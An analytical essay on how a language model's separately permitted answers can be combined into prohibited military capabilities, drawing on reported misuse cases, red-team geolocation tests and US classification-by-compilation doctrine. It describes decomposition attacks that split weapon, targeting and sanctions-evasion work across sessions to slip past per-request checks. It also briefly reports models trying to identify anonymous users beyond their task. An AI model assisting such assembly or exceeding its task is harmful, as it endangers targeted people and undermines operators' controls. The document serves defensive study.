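# How permitted answers from a language model can add up to a prohibited military capability

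## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to reply to whatever a user types. Armed forces use these programs to search, summarise and draft, and companies offer them to the public for similar work. Whoever runs a model can set it to refuse certain tasks, such as targeting and strike planning. Even when the model refuses these tasks as intended, a user can still obtain the forbidden product by asking for its parts separately.

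Suppose a headquarters gives its supply staff an assistant that is not allowed to help with targeting. A user asks it about the roads around a foreign port, the port's published shipping schedule, some equipment on the quay, and the week's weather. Supply officers need all of this information, so the assistant answers. Together, the four answers may give a planner a good part of what an attack on the port would require, even though the assistant had no reason to refuse any single request.

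### Scope and sessions

The rule in this example is a scope boundary, a written rule that sets which tasks a model may perform for which users. It may appear in a contract, a usage policy or the instructions that an organisation gives the model before anyone uses it. A piece is one output that the scope boundary permits when judged alone, such as the weather forecast. A prohibited whole is a product or capability that the boundary forbids, however the user obtains it. Assembling pieces breaches the boundary only if the boundary names the resulting product. If the headquarters had only listed requests to refuse, the user with the four answers would have broken no rule.

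A session is one continuous exchange with a model. The model composes each reply from the contents of the current session and normally has no access to other sessions, though some products carry notes over. Jason Van der Schyff, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought this limit was important in a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), he wrote that when operators divide their work into small queries that look harmless, models without lasting memory have trouble connecting them. This was his interpretation of how the campaign appeared to work, and it concerns only the information available to the model. The company that runs the model may keep a log of every session, but it's possible that no person or program reads those logs together.

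### Aggregation

Aggregation is the combining of pieces into a whole that is more sensitive or more capable than any of them. Sensitivity applies to information. The *data aggregation* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists the ways in which combined information can be more sensitive than its parts: it may be classified, or classified at a higher level, it may reveal who the people in an anonymous dataset are, or it may help an adversary. Capability is the better word for software, because several ordinary routines may together make a weapon work although none of them contains a secret. A completion set is a set of pieces that is enough to produce either kind of whole, but would not be enough if any piece were removed. The four answers about the port would form a completion set if they were enough for the plan and the planner needed all of them.

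The effect is much older than language models. American officials and courts dealt with it in paper records and used two terms for it. A compilation is a set of individually unclassified items that officials may classify as a whole. Mosaic theory is the argument that an agency may withhold individually harmless items because an adversary could combine them into something harmful.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes a naval example in *Information Environment* (2025). A hostile actor gathers Defense Department press releases, news stories, social media posts and ship coordinates, and uses them to project an aircraft carrier's route. The actor could then target the ship with uncrewed craft or sabotage it in port. The scenario is hypothetical and isn't evidence that anyone has done this, but officials from the Pentagon's intelligence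 and security office reviewed it and commented on its plausibility.

The carrier scenario doesn't require a language model, but a model reduces the work involved. GAO expects artificial intelligence to make combining such data faster and more accurate. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues more pointedly that much of the protection people and facilities have had from intelligence targeting has come more from cost than from secrecy. The data was already on the open internet or held by commercial sellers, but searching and correlating it took expensive analysts. If a model does that work cheaply, small groups that could never have hired the analysts can use the data, and states can exploit holdings they had left idle. This weakens the defence that the supply assistant gave out only public facts, because the work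 of finding and ordering them was still an obstacle.

### What a target package and a strike plan contain

A target package is the file assembled on one target to support a decision to strike it. The nearest official term is "target folder". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting by several armed services together, defines this as a paper or electronic folder of intelligence and related materials for planning and carrying out action against a specific target. The file generally covers the target's identity, location, function for the adversary, importance and vulnerability. A strike plan builds on this file and specifies which forces will act against which targets, by what means, when and under what restrictions.

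The Joint Chiefs of Staff arrange the work as a joint targeting cycle with six phases:

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent: the commander sets priorities and decides who may approve targets.
2. Target development and prioritization: staff examine possible targets and work out what kind of action against each would serve the objectives.
3. Capabilities analysis: staff weigh the available means against those targets.
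4. Commander's decision and force assignment: commanders match the analysis to the forces they have.
5. Mission planning and force execution: units plan their own part in detail and carry it out.
6. Combat assessment: staff judge how effective the earlier work was.

The names still appear to be current, since a U.S. Marine Corps targeting publication from April 2025 uses the same name for its first phase.

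Some steps in the cycle run at the same time, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe targeting as a function that needs many disciplines, including intelligence, operations, logistics and law. Detailed targeting also draws on country assessments and other standing intelligence products, many of which staff keep up to date in advance. A target package is therefore an aggregate even when a targeting staff makes it properly. An organisation that bars a model from "targeting" has to decide where in this process targeting begins, and wherever it draws the line, much of the raw material will be permitted.

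The official targeting process includes two tests, vetting and validation. In vetting, staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target. In validation, they make sure that the target meets the commander's objectives and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A package that a user assembles from a model's answers goes through neither test, though it may look much like an official one.

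### Three senses of "prohibited"

Calling a combined capability prohibited doesn't specify who prohibits it or on what ground. Three grounds are common, and a capability is prohibited on one but not another more often than one might expect.

The mildest is that the product lies outside the tool's assigned task. The supply assistant may not do targeting, but a targeting cell in the same building may, using its own software. An officer could properly work in both supply and targeting, so the information isn't secret from that officer. The prohibition protects the process, including vetting and validation, and the expectation that people use a tool for the job it was tested for. To enforce the prohibition, the organisation needs to know which task the output serves.

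A product may also be above the user's clearance (the level of secrets the state allows that person to see) or beyond the user's need to know (what the person's duties require). IADC Lexicon's *Data Aggregation* reproduces a US government definition of data aggregation in which the new information is more sensitive than its elements and the person who combined them never had permission to see the total. A supply clerk who asks only supply questions, all within the tool's assigned task, may still end up with the outline of a coming operation and so break a rule about secrets. The clerk's commander could have the same collection without objection. Enforcement therefore depends on who is asking and what information that person already has.

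Finally, the law or the supplier's terms may bar the product or its use. Both apply to how an answer is used, regardless of the user's clearance, but they differ in reach. The law of war governs a strike whatever software helped to plan it, while a supplier's terms cover only the customer's use of that supplier's product. Those terms can be stricter than the law or leave out things that worry people. Anthropic's policy for US government customers, as described in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, allows the Defense Department to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude but requires humans to make any decision on military targets. Some worries remain even when a human decides. In Scientific American, Peter Asaro, a scholar of autonomous weapons, points to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems that reportedly produce very large lists of targets for a human operator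 to approve. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets without supervision would not cover these systems, although they automate much of the targeting.

The same target package could therefore satisfy the supplier's terms, because an officer makes the decision, and still violate the scope boundary that the customer wrote for a supply tool. An organisation has to decide which prohibition it means before it can test whether its safeguards stop "prohibited" products.

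### Three kinds of aggregator

The people who combine the pieces also differ, mainly in their intentions and in how much the model's operator can find out about them.

An outsider using a public service has no clearance to exceed and no assigned military task, so only the law and the supplier's terms restrict what they may do. The supplier sees one or more accounts, may not know whether they belong to the same person, and does not see how the answers are used. Such users exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas of misuse. Cases reported in the press include guided-rocket software, in The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, and recommendations for targeting US naval forces based on public data, in Financial Express' *Iran used Claude AI to target US Navy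 warships*.

An authorised user who knowingly aggregates answers is in a very different position. The organisation issued the account, checked the person's background and can usually attach a name to each request. But the person also has a real job that explains most of the requests, and knows which questions colleagues ask without attracting notice. The motive could be espionage, or the user could be trying to meet a deadline when the proper system has a slow queue and the assistant is convenient. In the second case, the user may see combining the answers more as a shortcut than as a breach.

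A staff can also aggregate answers without noticing. One officer asks a model for a summary of recent traffic, another for a map, and a third for a list of equipment, and a fourth merges the results into a briefing. Nobody set out to make a target package, and perhaps nobody could say which edit turned the briefing into one. The Defense Department's concept of an insider threat, as GAO describes it, already covers people who unknowingly break a law or policy and might cause harm by doing so. GAO also found that nine of the ten defence organisations it examined did not consistently train their people, across all the relevant security areas, in the risks of publicly accessible digital information. The ten are not a representative sample, and the finding concerns press releases and phones, not what staff know about language models. Still, people who have not learned to see a pattern in public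 posts are unlikely to spot one in a shared folder of model answers.

The tool's ordinary use makes this harder. A source familiar with the military use of Claude told CBS News that it is mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise findings and bring out patterns. This work already combines information, and the organisation wants it done. Evidence of bad faith may help an investigator with the outsider and sometimes with the insider, but there is none to find with the unwitting staff.

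### The question of detection

The usual safeguard is a per-request check, a rule or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that allows or blocks a request without looking at earlier ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, however well such a check classifies individual requests, it cannot tell a step towards a harmful whole from everyday use when ordinary users ask for the same pieces. An operator can tighten the check until it blocks the pieces too, but this raises the false-block rate, the share of legitimate requests that a check refuses. In the port example, the tighter check would refuse supply officers who need to know about roads and weather.

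If a check on single requests cannot catch aggregation, two other checks might. The first is a stateful monitor, which also uses a record of earlier requests and answers. It depends on linkage, the ability of a service to tell that several requests serve the same person or group. Linkage is easier in a headquarters with named accounts than on a public website. The second check ignores the requests and examines the finished product at the assembly point, the place where someone puts the pieces together. This may be a shared document in the organisation's own system, which a reviewer can open, or a notebook that the model's operator will never see.

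## Reported cases of weapons and targeting work spread over many sessions

The main public evidence that people build prohibited products from a model's separate answers comes from Anthropic, which sells the model Claude. On 10 September 2026 it released a threat report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report is the company's most detailed account of the misuse of Claude. Six of its cases concern conventional weapons, such as missiles, armed drones and the systems that aim them. Anthropic places three of the actors in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and labels each GTG (Generative Threat Group) followed by a number. In the four cases that involved weapons development, the actors split their work across many sessions.

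Dividing a project doesn't by itself make it a case of aggregation. If a user openly asks for missile guidance in each of forty sessions, a per-request check could refuse all forty. The published cases include both plainly military requests and innocuous ones, often from the same user.

### Weapon and targeting software

GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen, worked on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance, navigation and control software, which steers a flying vehicle and keeps it stable. The members ran several copies of the model at once and assigned one to write code, another to do research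 and a third to review the code.

Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The cell did test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find the fault. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all of them. The company found the cell through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, banned its accounts, and shared information with public and private partners. The ban cut off further help from Claude, but the cell kept what it had already built, including a set of simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

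The Yemeni case includes both sorts of request. Civilian drones also use code that estimates a vehicle's position and holds it steady, so a check limited to this code would have little reason to refuse it. A question about a failed rocket test is harder to mistake for civilian work, at least if the user calls it a rocket test. Anthropic hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many of the answered requests were harmless when judged alone.

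GTG-17002, an actor in China, built a suite of about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for suppressing air defences (jamming, deceiving or destroying the radars and missile batteries that protect an area). The suite analysed an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications, and estimated what they could detect. It ranked them as targets, then assigned jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. Anthropic mapped the suite onto the joint targeting cycle, the six-phase process in US doctrine. Judging by the phase names, ranking targets belongs to target development, estimating jamming to capabilities analysis, and assigning flights to force assignment. If so, the software covers much of what a targeting staff does between receiving the commander's guidance and planning the mission.

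The actor developed the suite through 12 versions, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases, Patriot air-defence batteries and a command bunker. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the suite in an operation. It found this activity too through internal investigations, and banned the linked accounts. The actor had also connected the suite to a separate model on an internal network, and banning Claude accounts does not cut off access to that model.

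GTG-17002 is mainly a case of plainly military requests, such as ranking air-defence sites for suppression and drafting targeting instructions in Chinese, although some of the early modules may have looked like research, since the physics of radar detection is in textbooks. The change of scenario matters for aggregation because it gave a new meaning to code that Claude had already written, and whoever judged that code when the actor asked for it had no list of Taiwanese sites to consider.

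The other two software cases, both uncovered by internal investigations, were also plainly military. In GTG-27005, a team in Russia, probably freelance, set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In GTG-17001, an actor in China used Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system, parts of its fire-control software and a proposal of more than 200 pages, apparently for the Chinese navy.

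### Procurement and open-source intelligence

GTG-27006 is the clearest example of work made up of innocuous pieces, and it involved no weapon software. The user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was in Russia and sought goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic thinks these were probably for Russian government and defence-industry customers. The five lines of work covered German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, oxygen systems for aircrews, information technology and encryption systems, and a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

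Claude helped find intermediaries, request quotes in three languages, write tender documents and compare prices for roughly 40 items per tender. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane" and says this makes weapons-related procurement particularly hard to identify. Any purchasing department sends similar requests. Together, they supported routing European goods to Russian recipients through third countries when direct supply was blocked. A scope boundary that named only target packages and weapon software wouldn't cover this supply route, though trade law and the supplier's terms could both forbid it.

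Alongside the mundane requests, the user had Claude write briefings in Russian for a director that openly described the purpose as getting round European trade controls. Someone who read one would have understood the supplier searches too, but only if they knew that both came from the same user. The user had secured the hospital contract, and some of the correspondence concerned an order described as already shipped. Anthropic could not confirm the final customer for every order. It says it detected breaches of its usage and regional policies and banned the account, but it does not explain what first drew its attention.

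GTG-17003, an actor in China, assembled information in a similar way. It claimed to be a defence intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, the actor asked about directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with focused energy such as microwaves. One of these weapons, a vehicle-mounted microwave system for use against drone swarms, had become public only days before. The actor tried to identify a particular component and its supplier, reassessing the candidates as evidence came in. Its stated aims were to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems.

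The material came from open sources, including more than a dozen public and commercial databases. Journalists, investors and students of defence policy could ask many of the same questions. The finished products were briefings for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state-security leaders. One report, on a foreign military's microwave programmes, ran to 23 pages. Anthropic does not report whether the actor found the right supplier. It inferred state-grade methods from the breadth and structure of the work, which is a reasonable inference, but a good private analyst could produce similar work. As in the procurement case, the company says it detected and banned the account but does not explain how it found the account.

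### The Iran-linked work on US naval forces

One of the surveillance cases also resembles target development. GTG-30005, an Iran-linked actor, used Claude to collect and analyse public data and to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the Middle East. CBS News covered the case on 16 September 2026 in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, an article about how outside experts saw the danger.

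With Claude's help, the actor built a program that compiled what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The handbooks contained a list of US personnel taken from captions on public military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The actor also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in the kinds of communications and control equipment found aboard ships.

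This is close to GAO's hypothetical aircraft carrier case. The information was public, and ship enthusiasts and security researchers collect some of it for their own purposes. Together, it relates to several headings of an official target folder, such as identity, location and vulnerability. The word "targeting" in the output was more suspicious. If the actor also used it in requests, a check on each request could have flagged it, but Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the requests.

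Mint notes in *US-Iran war* that Anthropic does not say whether the operators successfully used the material to attack a vessel or base. The company also does not say that the handbooks fixed a ship's position accurately enough for a strike. The evidence supports the view that the answers were combined into a targeting aid, but this may have fallen well short of a completion set for an attack. Anthropic banned the account, developed new detections and told government authorities, but again did not say how it had found the actor. The same account had also produced software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform.

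### How far the cases can be trusted

All of these accounts come from Anthropic, the supplier, which read the conversations, judged who the users were and chose what to publish. The cyber part of its report cites a July 2026 Microsoft publication on the method of attack used in one Russian espionage operation, but the report names no comparable outside study for the weapons cases. The company also has a stake in how readers respond, since the cases present it as a capable investigator and it uses the tests released alongside them to argue for policies such as protecting democracies' lead in computing chips. However, it also conceded that its safeguards had let some of the Yemeni cell's requests through and that the cell still had its tools after the ban, and a company has little reason to invent such failures.

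Outside specialists had already questioned Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, took the report to imply that the attacker had used existing tools, with an AI agent operating them in place of a person. He thought the only change for defenders was that they had less time to react. The same question of how much the model added applies to the weapons cases. Anthropic says that the actors who developed weapons already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. They evidently found Claude useful, but it is unknown how much longer the work would have taken without it.

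Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had models write flight software for simulated drones. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, struck a parked, easily visible car on 80% of launches, but its hit rate across all nine settings was 20%, and no model coped consistently with camouflage, evasion or decoys. The models worked without human help or the internet, so the team regards the results as a lower bound on their abilities. The tests make it plausible that Claude contributed working code to real projects, but they don't measure how much it helped people who were already engineers.

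Anthropic's weapons cases don't show whether such projects are rare or common. The company says that the cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel. It gives no total for weapons-related bans and no estimate of the cases it missed. By contrast, its separate study of cyber misuse drew on 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026, which at least allows a count among the accounts it caught.

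Missed cases may also contain fewer openly military requests than the published ones. Investigators who look for weapons development will tend to find users who mention weapons. Someone who asks only innocuous questions and assembles the answers in a private notebook is much harder to find. The plainly military requests in most of the published cases could therefore reflect how people work, or only which people the company noticed.

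One result elsewhere in the threat report suggests that this gap is real. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor building tools for domestic surveillance, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when similar work arrived in smaller parts. The size of the gap is unknown because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller parts, and the evidence comes from a single actor rather than a controlled comparison.

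The attributions are assessments of varying strength. The user in the anti-torpedo case posed as an American defence manufacturer. The Russian drone team claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. For GTG-17002, account data and flagged content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* notes that this attribution does not say outright that the army used Claude. China's foreign ministry told reporters that it was not aware of the report and that the government opposes smears against the country, according to The Straits Times.

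Press headlines often attributed the activity more firmly than Anthropic had. *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) identifies the state itself as the user, whereas Anthropic had described an Iran-linked actor. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) describes the Yemeni cell as rebels. The Straits Times was more careful, noting that Anthropic had not said whether the actors belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls most of northern Yemen.

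### Tests of locating people from fragments

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built tests to measure how well models can do the analytical part of this work. The tests cover two steps in intelligence targeting: "finding," which means identifying a person or thing of interest, and "fixing," which means tying it to a place and time.

The first test concerned finding. The team used a model to generate social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. From these it made 200 tasks: 68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. A model had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person, and then sort the people by their interest to an investigator. The team scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are right) and recall (the share of the true answers that it finds):

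F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula lowers the score when precision and recall are far apart. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 gets 0.45, well below the ordinary average of 0.6, so it can't score well by returning only the few most likely matches.

Claude Mythos Preview did best on both tasks. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. It roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. A typical task contained about 37,000 words. The team estimates that a person would need two and a half hours just to read that much, while Mythos Preview finished its full assessment in about 11 minutes. The invented posts were repetitive and somewhat artificial, and the team treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a forecast of performance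 on real people.

The team used real data to test fixing. In one test, models had to locate 6,000 Flickr photographs from the image alone, without search tools or the location data attached to the file. In the other, they had a restricted search tool and had to locate the homes of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a week of posts. The posts came from a public 2010 dataset, and the team defined a home as the centre of the area from which the user had posted most. Half of the guesses fell within the median error shown in the table.

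| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Homes: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

The team compared the models' results on photographs with those of people playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess a location from street imagery. Players in the top 0.01% had a median error of 151 km, and those in the much lower Gold Division had a median error of 1,714 km. The team therefore believes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures and could move around within the scene, which helped them. The models' photographs came from Flickr, whose users may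 photograph landmarks more often than a street camera does, and that would favour the models.

In the test with posts, always guessing New York City gave a median error of 727 km, so every model was far better than chance. Because the dataset had been public for years, the team also checked whether the models had memorised it. It gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 other users, and no model did better than the New York guess. Even so, an error of 20 km generally gets no closer than the right metropolitan area. At least one of six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. (The sixth was GLM 5.2, which did about as well as Sonnet 5.)

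The models located 95 of those 135 people because they had named a dormitory, a venue, a street or something similar, and the team attributed another 23 mostly to luck. The remaining 17 had disclosed no such place. The models located them by combining dialect, slang, local broadcasters, transit lines, events and sports teams, each of which is a weak clue on its own. These 17 people were 1% of the sample, so precise location from weak clues alone was uncommon under these conditions. Anthropic suspects that unrestricted searching and several rounds of work on each person would raise the figure, but it did not test this. It also did not test locating someone in near-real time on a thinly populated battlefield, which is closer to what a strike requires.

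The models often tried to identify the anonymous users, although the task was only to locate them. One user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each searched surname or genealogy records and correctly identified the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home. The evaluators had asked a single question about each person, and the models gathered and combined the information while answering it.

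## Classification by compilation and the mosaic argument in court

In the Twitter test, models sometimes located a person by combining clues that revealed little individually. Officials who hold government records have long faced the same problem. American presidents have set rules on compilations by executive order, while the mosaic theory developed mainly in the courts.

### The three tests for a compilation

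President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which governs how federal officials classify information to protect national security. Under section 1.7(e), they may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it passes three tests:

1. The compiled information reveals an additional association or relationship.
2. That association or relationship meets the order's standards for classification.
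3. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

Suppose an army supply office holds three unclassified records: a battalion's order for cold-weather clothing, the charter of a ship to a northern port in March, and a notice cancelling the battalion's leave that month. Together they suggest that the battalion will sail north in March. No single record connects the unit, the place and the date, so the set passes the first and third tests. If the charter named the battalion, the other two records would add little, and an official would have to consider classifying the charter.

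The second test is the most demanding because it includes all the conditions that apply to any other secret. An original classification authority, an official authorised in writing to classify information for the first time, must make the decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, weapons systems or operations. The official must also conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. However clever the deduction was, the set fails this test if the battalion is going to an exercise that the army plans to announce anyway.

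When there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified. They may not classify information to hide a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment.

The order also lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. An officer who works out the battalion's destination on a government computer has probably produced information that the order covers, but a stranger who works it out from public notices and writes it in a private notebook has not. The order therefore offers a way to think about the problem of outsiders using a public language model, but it usually doesn't legally prohibit what they do.

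The order was still in force in August 2026. That month, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, named it as the source of the current rules.

### Who decides, and what the marking must explain

The implementing rule, *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, binds every executive agency. It treats most decisions about compilations as derivative classification, which means applying a decision that an original classification authority has already made. The authority normally records that decision in a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a programme or mission that need protection and the classification level of each. Someone who combines the clothing order with the ship's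 charter would look up the combination in the guide and mark the document accordingly.

If the compilation reveals something new that meets the criteria for classification, the person who made it has to refer it to an original classification authority. Under Executive Order 13526, employees and contractors without that authority must protect the material in the meantime and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The procedure depends on the person suspecting that the combination is sensitive.

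The person who marks a classified compilation puts a (U) for "unclassified" beside each unclassified portion but marks the document as a whole at the higher level, so a Secret document may consist entirely of unclassified paragraphs. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires clear instructions on when the portions form a classified compilation and when they don't. Without these, a reader could not tell whether it was safe to copy one paragraph into an email, and might unknowingly copy several that together reveal the secret. The rule has separate provisions for the results of database queries, which resemble a model's answers more closely than a typed report does.

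*Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a Department of Defense manual, assigns most of this work to the officials who approve the guides. They must decide which compilations are classified and describe them clearly enough that users know what is classified, at what level and for how long. They should also check whether another authority has already classified the same compilation. If a guide lacks detail, its users will interpret it themselves, which can lead to too much secrecy or too little.

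The manual cautions officials against classifying data merely because a large amount of it is in one place, unless they can explain how its release would damage national security. The combined portions must reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

The manual is broader in other respects. It allows items classified at one level to be classified higher when combined, a case that section 1.7(e) does not mention. A checklist for guide writers also covers whether a capability is susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence, although this is half of one question in a long list.

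The Navy had worried about quantity much earlier. On 21 July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions on classification guides. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, each told Navy classifiers to "consider classification by compilation" when they updated their guides, because of the large volume of data on Navy networks and websites. An earlier executive order was then in force, but its section 1.7(e) had the same wording. The Navy used volume as a reason to look for sensitive combinations, which is compatible with the later manual, under which volume is not a sufficient reason to classify them.

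The Federation of American Scientists argues that classification by compilation is disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

### Quist's case for classifying the revealing item

The federation recommended a critical study of the subject, *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), by Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge K-25 Site in Tennessee. Quist thought much of the disagreement came from loose use of the word "compilation". He defined it as an orderly arrangement of existing materials gathered from many sources into one document.

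Quist then asked whether the compiler had added anything of substance. A clerk can copy the distances between a state's cities from public road maps into a table, which is convenient but contains nothing that was not in the maps. An expert who selects the reliable figures from a mass of published data, or comments on their accuracy, adds substantive value. Officials can classify the expert's document on ordinary grounds if the addition is secret in itself or becomes secret by association with the other material. Quist proposed that a compilation should not be classified if every item, including the context, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

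He derived this from what people in the field sometimes call the keystone principle. The Department of Energy did not allow anyone to divide classified information into parts that were all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece has to stay secret, or anyone could reassemble the picture. So a picture made entirely of properly unclassified pieces cannot be secret. If it does reveal a secret, someone probably treated one of the pieces as unclassified by mistake, and the sound remedy is to find that piece and classify it.

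Quist's example was the Pentagon, which left the titles of classified research projects unclassified but sometimes classified lists of them because a list revealed trends in research. He argued that if the trends needed protection, the individual titles did too, since an adversary could otherwise collect them and make the same list. Classifying only the government's copy costs money and protects nothing. It also damages the credibility of the classification system, because the people who handle secrets can see that this one can't be protected. A Pentagon committee led by C. A. Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defense, had reached a similar view in 1956 and called the practice an "attempt to do the impossible".

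Quist also offered an arithmetical argument, which is weaker. The release of an unclassified item causes zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero. This assumes that damage is additive, so that for two items *a* and *b*

D(*a* and *b*) = D(*a*) + D(*b*).

The people who classify compilations disagree. They think two items together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, because neither item contains the relationship between them.

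He could have made a better argument from the later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, where he wrote that officials should judge each item as if whoever receives it is an expert who knows all the related unclassified information. Releasing *b* to someone who already has *a* causes damage of D(*a* and *b*) − D(*a*), which may be large even if *b* would be harmless to anyone else. On his assumption, *b* was never safe to release. The same reasoning applies to *a* if the recipient already has *b*, so it doesn't settle which item to classify.

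In some sets, no item is more sensitive than the rest. Quist considered a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and asked whether a list of 23 or 499 would be classified. He used the case to criticise vague thresholds, such as guidance that classified "substantially complete" inventories of communications-security material. A clerk who decides whether this means 75% or 95% is making an original classification decision without the authority to make one.

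Quist's own remedy is also hard to apply to the silos, since no single location reveals the rest. He quoted a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin on a similar problem in production and shipping records. The commission's solution was to classify enough individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the remainder. If 400 silo locations were enough to give away something important, officials would have to classify at least 101 of the 500, leaving no more than 399 unclassified. This would hinder people who needed those 101 locations for ordinary work, although each was as harmless as the others.

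Quist considered making an exception for compilations that take great effort to produce. Officials sometimes classify scientific data to make an adversary spend resources on obtaining it. He rejected the exception because gathering existing facts takes labour but no expertise in the subject, and because most American courts did not count such labour in copyright or trade-secret cases either. Anthropic argues that people and facilities have owed much of their protection to the effort that analysis takes. If Quist is right, officials should not use classification to keep analysis difficult when every fact is already public.

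A language model, however, can go beyond clerical work by choosing the relevant facts from a large collection, ranking them and commenting on their reliability. Quist treated these contributions as substantive value. Under his rule, a file made this way could be classified even if all its sources were unclassified.

Quist also suspected that the Pentagon had partly created its own problem by requiring writers to classify each paragraph separately. A writer who does this may overlook the connections between paragraphs, and someone then has to invoke compilation to correct the marking of the whole document. The Department of Energy did not mark individual paragraphs in its documents on nuclear secrets, partly because a paragraph has to be judged in the context of the others. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified. Checking each request to a language model separately has the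 same weakness as paragraph marking, because the check can miss connections between requests.

### Requests for the whole list

These disputes reached the courts mainly through the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records. Agencies must release them unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers properly classified information. Quist discussed several cases in which the requester wanted a full list of items that were individually unclassified.

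In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The district court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, and pointed out that different people could avoid the compilation problem by requesting them one unit at a time. The Army replied in a sworn statement that it would have uncovered such an attempt very early and would have refused to provide the ratings, but the judge wasn't convinced.

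The appeals court reversed the decision. It deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation, relying on statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified. It also accepted that the full set of ratings was more sensitive than the individual ones. Quist found this unpersuasive because a reader could deduce the supposedly added information, the Army's overall combat potential, from the individual ratings. Immediately after refusing the reporter's request for the full set, the Army had changed its regulation to make the ratings of single units Confidential, which was the remedy Quist favoured.

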